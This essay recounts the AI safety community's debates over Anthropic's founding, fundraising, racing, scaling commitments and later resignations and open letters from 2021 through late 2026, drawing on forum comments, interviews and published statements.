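The comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* turned into a dispute about prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI systems built with roughly current methods. This was Anthropic's whole research plan. adamShimi, who had been very critical of OpenAI after the departures, was angry with Yudkowsky. He wrote that every researcher he knew, apart from Yudkowsky and some of MIRI's core staff, thought prosaic alignment was possible, though perhaps very hard. He later apologised for his tone.

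Other readers pointed out that "possible" and "likely to happen in time" are different claims, and that Yudkowsky was mostly disputing the second. One reasoned that if superintelligence turned out to be a distant descendant of GPT-3 with some additional training, understanding systems like GPT-3 would be exceptionally important. Someone who was almost certainly Yudkowsky took the opposite view to Jones, replying that experiments might shed light on small pieces of the problem, but that nothing resembling the whole of it would appear "until you are just about ready to die". Neither side could prove its case without the dangerous systems they were arguing about.

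### How much anyone wrote about racing

Very little written concern about Anthropic joining a race survives from these months. The clearest example is a single question under *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. A reader noted that people were discussing whether OpenAI had increased the overall risk from AI, and asked why anyone should believe that this work would reduce it. No other comment addresses the question, though Jones did answer a criticism of his interview advice and a query about working from home. The other comments are mostly about remote work, skills and Anthropic's hiring.

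A LessWrong commenter on the Yudkowsky transcript, probably writing soon after its publication, went further and expected all the leading labs to "floor the gas pedal" whatever anyone did. The commenter thought that anyone who had truly absorbed the danger would stop pushing the limits of AI capabilities until alignment was as close to solved as it could be in advance. The comment does not name Anthropic, but its argument rules out any safety-first frontier lab that tries to match or beat its rivals' models.

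Most of the remaining case against Anthropic has to be drawn from people who were making other points. On 29 November, Jones (2021) sent his recruitment pitch to a mailing list for women in machine learning, saying that contributing to major machine-learning libraries was "what all our research reduces to". Engineers with that skill can make models more capable just as easily as they can make them safer. Yudkowsky supplied the argument about publishing. He also described how a cautious developer could become reckless if its fear of an arms race led it to push ahead too fast. He didn't accuse Anthropic of this, and he thought its leaders would be more likely than most to hold back. Nobody in these exchanges combined these points to argue that Anthropic's existence would make DeepMind or OpenAI move faster.

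### Advice for donors

A pseudonymous effective altruist who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors every year wrote a few lines about Anthropic in December 2021. The reviewer called it "highly safety aligned" and a potentially good place to work, but did not expect a well-funded start-up to want donations. The review covered research up to 30 November and Anthropic published its first paper the next day, so the favourable verdict rested on who the founders were. The reviewer also warned readers to assume possible conflicts of interest with every organisation in the review, and said that some of these conflicts could not be made public.

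The reviewer gave OpenAI and DeepMind much longer entries and judged both fairly favorably, describing OpenAI as a leading AGI developer with a significant focus on safety, and DeepMind as arguably the most advanced in the world, with a very sophisticated safety team. Both had published work that the reviewer classed as capabilities research. OpenAI's included a paper on a model that writes code, which also contained a possible lesson about safety. Anthropic had not yet published anything comparable.

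The founders' stated reasons for leaving OpenAI didn't fully make sense to the reviewer, who was unclear why they couldn't have done the same safety work there. Rumours didn't help, because two commenters had heard quite different things. One, commenting on the Yudkowsky transcript, had heard that OpenAI was moving its more theoretical safety researchers into machine learning and having others make sure that GPT-3 wasn't racist, which wasn't the work that excited them.

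The founders discussed their reasons on 4 March 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. The host, Lucas Perry, asked what they had intended in forming the company and whether its work included existential safety, which the launch announcement had not mentioned. He also asked which properties of present models might matter for existential safety later, and why Anthropic worked on large models. Jones had tried to answer both of these questions in November. Dario Amodei said the group wanted to set its own strategy, which partly answers the reviewer, since OpenAI could have given them safety work but not control of the company. His explanation does not address the question a commenter had put to Jones, whether any of this would reduce the overall risk.

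## How the hopes and fears of 2021 were judged later, 2022 to December 2026

When Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI, some LessWrong users feared that the company would have hardly anyone left working on alignment. In 2022 someone posted figures that seemed to show otherwise. Of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split, four still worked at the company and none had gone to Anthropic.

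An effective altruist replied with a list of departures, drawn from LinkedIn and other public information, that made the figures look less reassuring. The team had lost its leader, Paul Christiano, and two senior people, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen it or helped guide its research. The count left out Chris Olah, whose interpretability team was separate, and three policy staff who had also gone to Anthropic. But OpenAI had since hired Jan Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo. The person who made the list had looked less carefully for new hires than for departures, and knew little about OpenAI from the inside. The person who had posted the figures then added a note that they didn't give a complete picture.

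OpenAI therefore still had a working alignment team in 2022, as Christiano had told LessWrong readers the year before, but the company had lost many of the senior people who might have defended that team's work.

### Head of safety or head of research

In 2023, LessWrong users disagreed over a description of Anthropic's founders as people who formerly led safety and policy at OpenAI. One user called it "misleading at best" because Dario Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another replied that the description was true because he had also led safety efforts.

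Both were right about Amodei's career. The critic argued that nobody who hears "head of safety" pictures someone who spent the last two years running the company's main effort to build stronger models. One participant considered GPT-3 a failure of judgement and a bad sign about Amodei's commitment to alignment, but acknowledged that he still seemed to have been leading safety researchers at the time.

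In 2021 the Financial Times reported only that the founders had left OpenAI over "differences over the group's direction". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. This account is more specific, but the former employees gave it after five years of rivalry between the two companies.

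### Near the front, but not at it

Hardly anyone had written in 2021 that a third lab might push the others to move faster. People said so openly in March 2023, when Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, a long account of its strategy, and its staff answered questions about it on LessWrong. The company had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic then began offering Claude to customers, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

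An Anthropic employee had recently told one commenter that the company wanted to stay "near the front of the pack" to keep its research relevant, but not lead, because that would speed up the race. The commenter thought this plausibly reasonable but objected to even a narrow lead, and Claude seemed to have been ahead of anything the public could use when it came out. The commenter was unsure of having read the essay correctly, and noted that other labs might have had equally strong models in private. The commenter's bigger complaint was that OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were accelerating AI by racing each other.

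Another user thought Anthropic deserved a fair bit of credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, since doing so could probably have brought it a lot of investment. A third doubted that the restraint had achieved much. This user believed that OpenAI employees had found out what Claude could do, and guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic helped set off the boom in AI products even though it had not released Claude.

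The defender answered by ranking a company's options from best to worst for slowing AI down. It could build nothing, build something in complete secrecy, build something that competitors hear about, promote it with demonstrations, or release it to customers. By that standard, Anthropic's conduct in 2022 was somewhere in the middle, while OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. Someone else warned against praising a company merely because it had avoided the two worst options.

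Commercial pressure was already strong inside the company when Vendrov joined its staff of about forty in late 2022, according to his *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He expected to help decide how to deploy the models for the public good, but found that his colleagues had mostly settled on automating customer support and similar tasks. They would use the revenue to raise more money, then train bigger models and do more research. He also remembers a co-founder objecting to an evening of free sushi because "we're not here to get rich and eat caviar". Vendrov wrote from memory, nearly four years later, about a junior job that had made him unhappy.

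The 2023 discussion also tested one of the better arguments for founding the lab, Olah's hope in 2021 that researchers could predict the safety of larger models from smaller ones. An Anthropic researcher said on LessWrong that sudden changes in safety were "very possible". The staff tended to expect some continuity but weren't confident of it.

A critic thought this was a reason to stop. Language models had been almost unable to add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size let them get 80% of the sums right. If Anthropic expected its larger models to surprise it, the critic argued, it should first work out exactly how GPT-4 had gained abilities that GPT-3 lacked, and show that it could control the models it already had. An Anthropic researcher had already told another user that the staff, on average, gave roughly equal weight to alignment being easy, hard or nearly impossible,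 and that a one-third chance of the last was "absolutely terrifying". The critic found this too convenient, because the company could answer any objection by pointing to a different scenario.

### Would it have happened anyway?

In September 2025 a critic who had supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, argued that the whole community had made a mistake in 2021 by giving money, recruits and praise to people who had done more than almost anyone to speed up AI. The critic said this was not a balanced analysis.

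Much of the evidence came from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. In her account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot, and some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. By the critic's count, four of Anthropic's seven founders had also written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed every competitor that bigger models would be better. Hao reports that the group felt it had to leave quickly because the cost of competing at the frontier would keep rising.

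The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have built these models anyway. The critic replied that Google's executives had refused to put much more money into large language models until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese companies had waited too. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 thought many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and did not consider Hao a reliable source on the company. The employee had seen joining as "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity", and still did. The employee regretted lacking the time or energy to answer in detail, and said these views rested partly on information that wasn't public.

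Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first investment round, answered in the comments. He said critics often asked why anyone worried about AI would invest in it, and usually assumed, wrongly, that AI would advance much more slowly without his money. He argued that prominent AI founders had no trouble raising funds, and that if he and Dustin Moskovitz had refused, Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. In his view, the founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to shape their early plans.

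Tallinn conceded it was plausible that investors known for caring about AI safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. He also accepted that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. By that reasoning, a general habit of refusing to invest might make a difference even if one refusal might not. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, had declined a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said that the same worry about approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it at around that time in a call with "nate & eliezer", presumably Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. If Tallinn remembers correctly, people were debating the issue in private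 when almost nobody was writing about it. He still didn't think it would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

If Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest, others might well have funded Anthropic, as Tallinn claimed, but he can't know this as surely as he put it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million about a year later, and Amazon eventually invested $8 billion. In May 2021, however, Anthropic had no product, and Matt Clifford was telling his readers that hardly anyone thought a start-up could compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. Venture capitalists also could not have provided the safety community's approval, which may have mattered more than the money to the engineers who applied.

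If Anthropic had never existed and its founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI would have kept the people who built GPT-3, including, according to one second-hand report, two of its four best engineers, and might have moved faster. AI would clearly have slowed down only if the founders had given up capabilities work, and nothing suggests that they were considering it.

The critic's best evidence, about Google and China, concerns the effects of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The founders had finished GPT-3 before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT without them. Refusing to back Anthropic in 2021 could not have undone GPT-3, and it would have affected ChatGPT only if the 30% guess about Claude is correct. The case against the founders' work at OpenAI is therefore much stronger than the case against the people who funded them afterwards, at least for the first two years.

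Anthropic's defenders also have to show that other labs are safer because of it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) lists this as "probably" true among the points in the company's favour, then criticises its strategy at length. The clearest example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic promised stricter safeguads as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. The AI Safety Camp critic agreed that Anthropic's lobbying had helped to produce them, but thought the policies were weak and had distracted governments from real regulation. The British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that year, so some might have appeared anyway.

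### What Amodei told his early supporters

Late in 2025 another critic collected evidence that Anthropic's leaders had given early supporters reason to expect a lab that would not push the frontier. Moskovitz reportedly came away from talks with Amodei believing this was an explicit policy. Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, did too, according to the critic's undisclosed sources. Gwern, who had talked with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only "second-best" ones, waiting for a competitor to go first.

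In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as leading the frontier. When a LessWrong user at a social event raised the discrepancy between this and Anthropic's earlier stance on holding back, some employees said that holding back had been a priority at the time but "never an explicit commitment". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, said that month that the later strategy was to make commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, then scale and release models only within its limits.

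These recollections can't show what Amodei promised in 2021. The only dated conversation took place seventeen months after the launch, and the company had said in its launch announcement that it wanted to build "more capable" systems. But three people with no obvious reason to coordinate formed much the same impression, and Amodei may have given it without making a promise. The difference between an impression and a promise would have mattered little to an investor deciding whether to support the company.

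### The break of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause AI development under certain conditions. The argument for the change was that a company keeping such a promise alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, replied in the newsletter article *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* that this reasoning produces a "vicious cycle", because looser commitments speed up AI development and give every company a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, thought Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots were already doing, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

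The employee who joined in 2021 had said that a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy would be a reason to resign. A LessWrong user asked what that was worth if the company could change the policy whenever it became too expensive to follow.

Others did resign, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left in September, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blamed competition for pushing every frontier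 company to spend too little on safety, and did not single out Anthropic.

In 2021 effective altruists encouraged people to work at Anthropic. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter advising those who put safety first to leave frontier companies. Bengio (2026) granted that staff had far more information and resources than outsiders, which were real reasons to stay. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the AI race enough, and he rejected each company's claim that only it would use advanced AI morally. The letter also invited readers to join organisations like LawZero, his own nonprofit.

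The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more divided, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic had a decent chance if alignment mainly requires competence and good intentions, but that the outlook was grim, whichever lab leads, if it requires much more. Yudkowsky had said something similar but less hopeful in 2021.

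On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI might escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's announcement of support, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the signatories "a rare coalition". They included Soares, who had apparently advised Tallinn in 2021, and Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind. They also included the technology founders Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who are not known for wanting AI to slow down, so the statement is not simply the AI safety community's verdict. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to start "a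 race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

Amodei had by then called for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. The rules would bind every frontier lab, so the objection that one company gains nothing by stopping alone would not apply.

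Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until he resigned in the summer of 2026, gave the most direct answer to whether the company should exist. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he believed the founders had been sincere, but was no longer confident that Anthropic had made the world better. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He knew the earliest stage only second-hand, and the plans Anthropic announced at its launch sound less hesitant than he described.

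Zarkesh credited Anthropic for recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But he thought it had pressured OpenAI and Google, and had helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's outputs. He traced the problem to the reason for founding the company. If Anthropic has to stay ahead because nobody else is trustworthy, its staff have an incentive to keep distrusting everyone else, since a kinder view of OpenAI would make their work harder to justify. Any agreement to slow down would require the labs to trust one another, and he feared that Anthropic would find this especially difficult.
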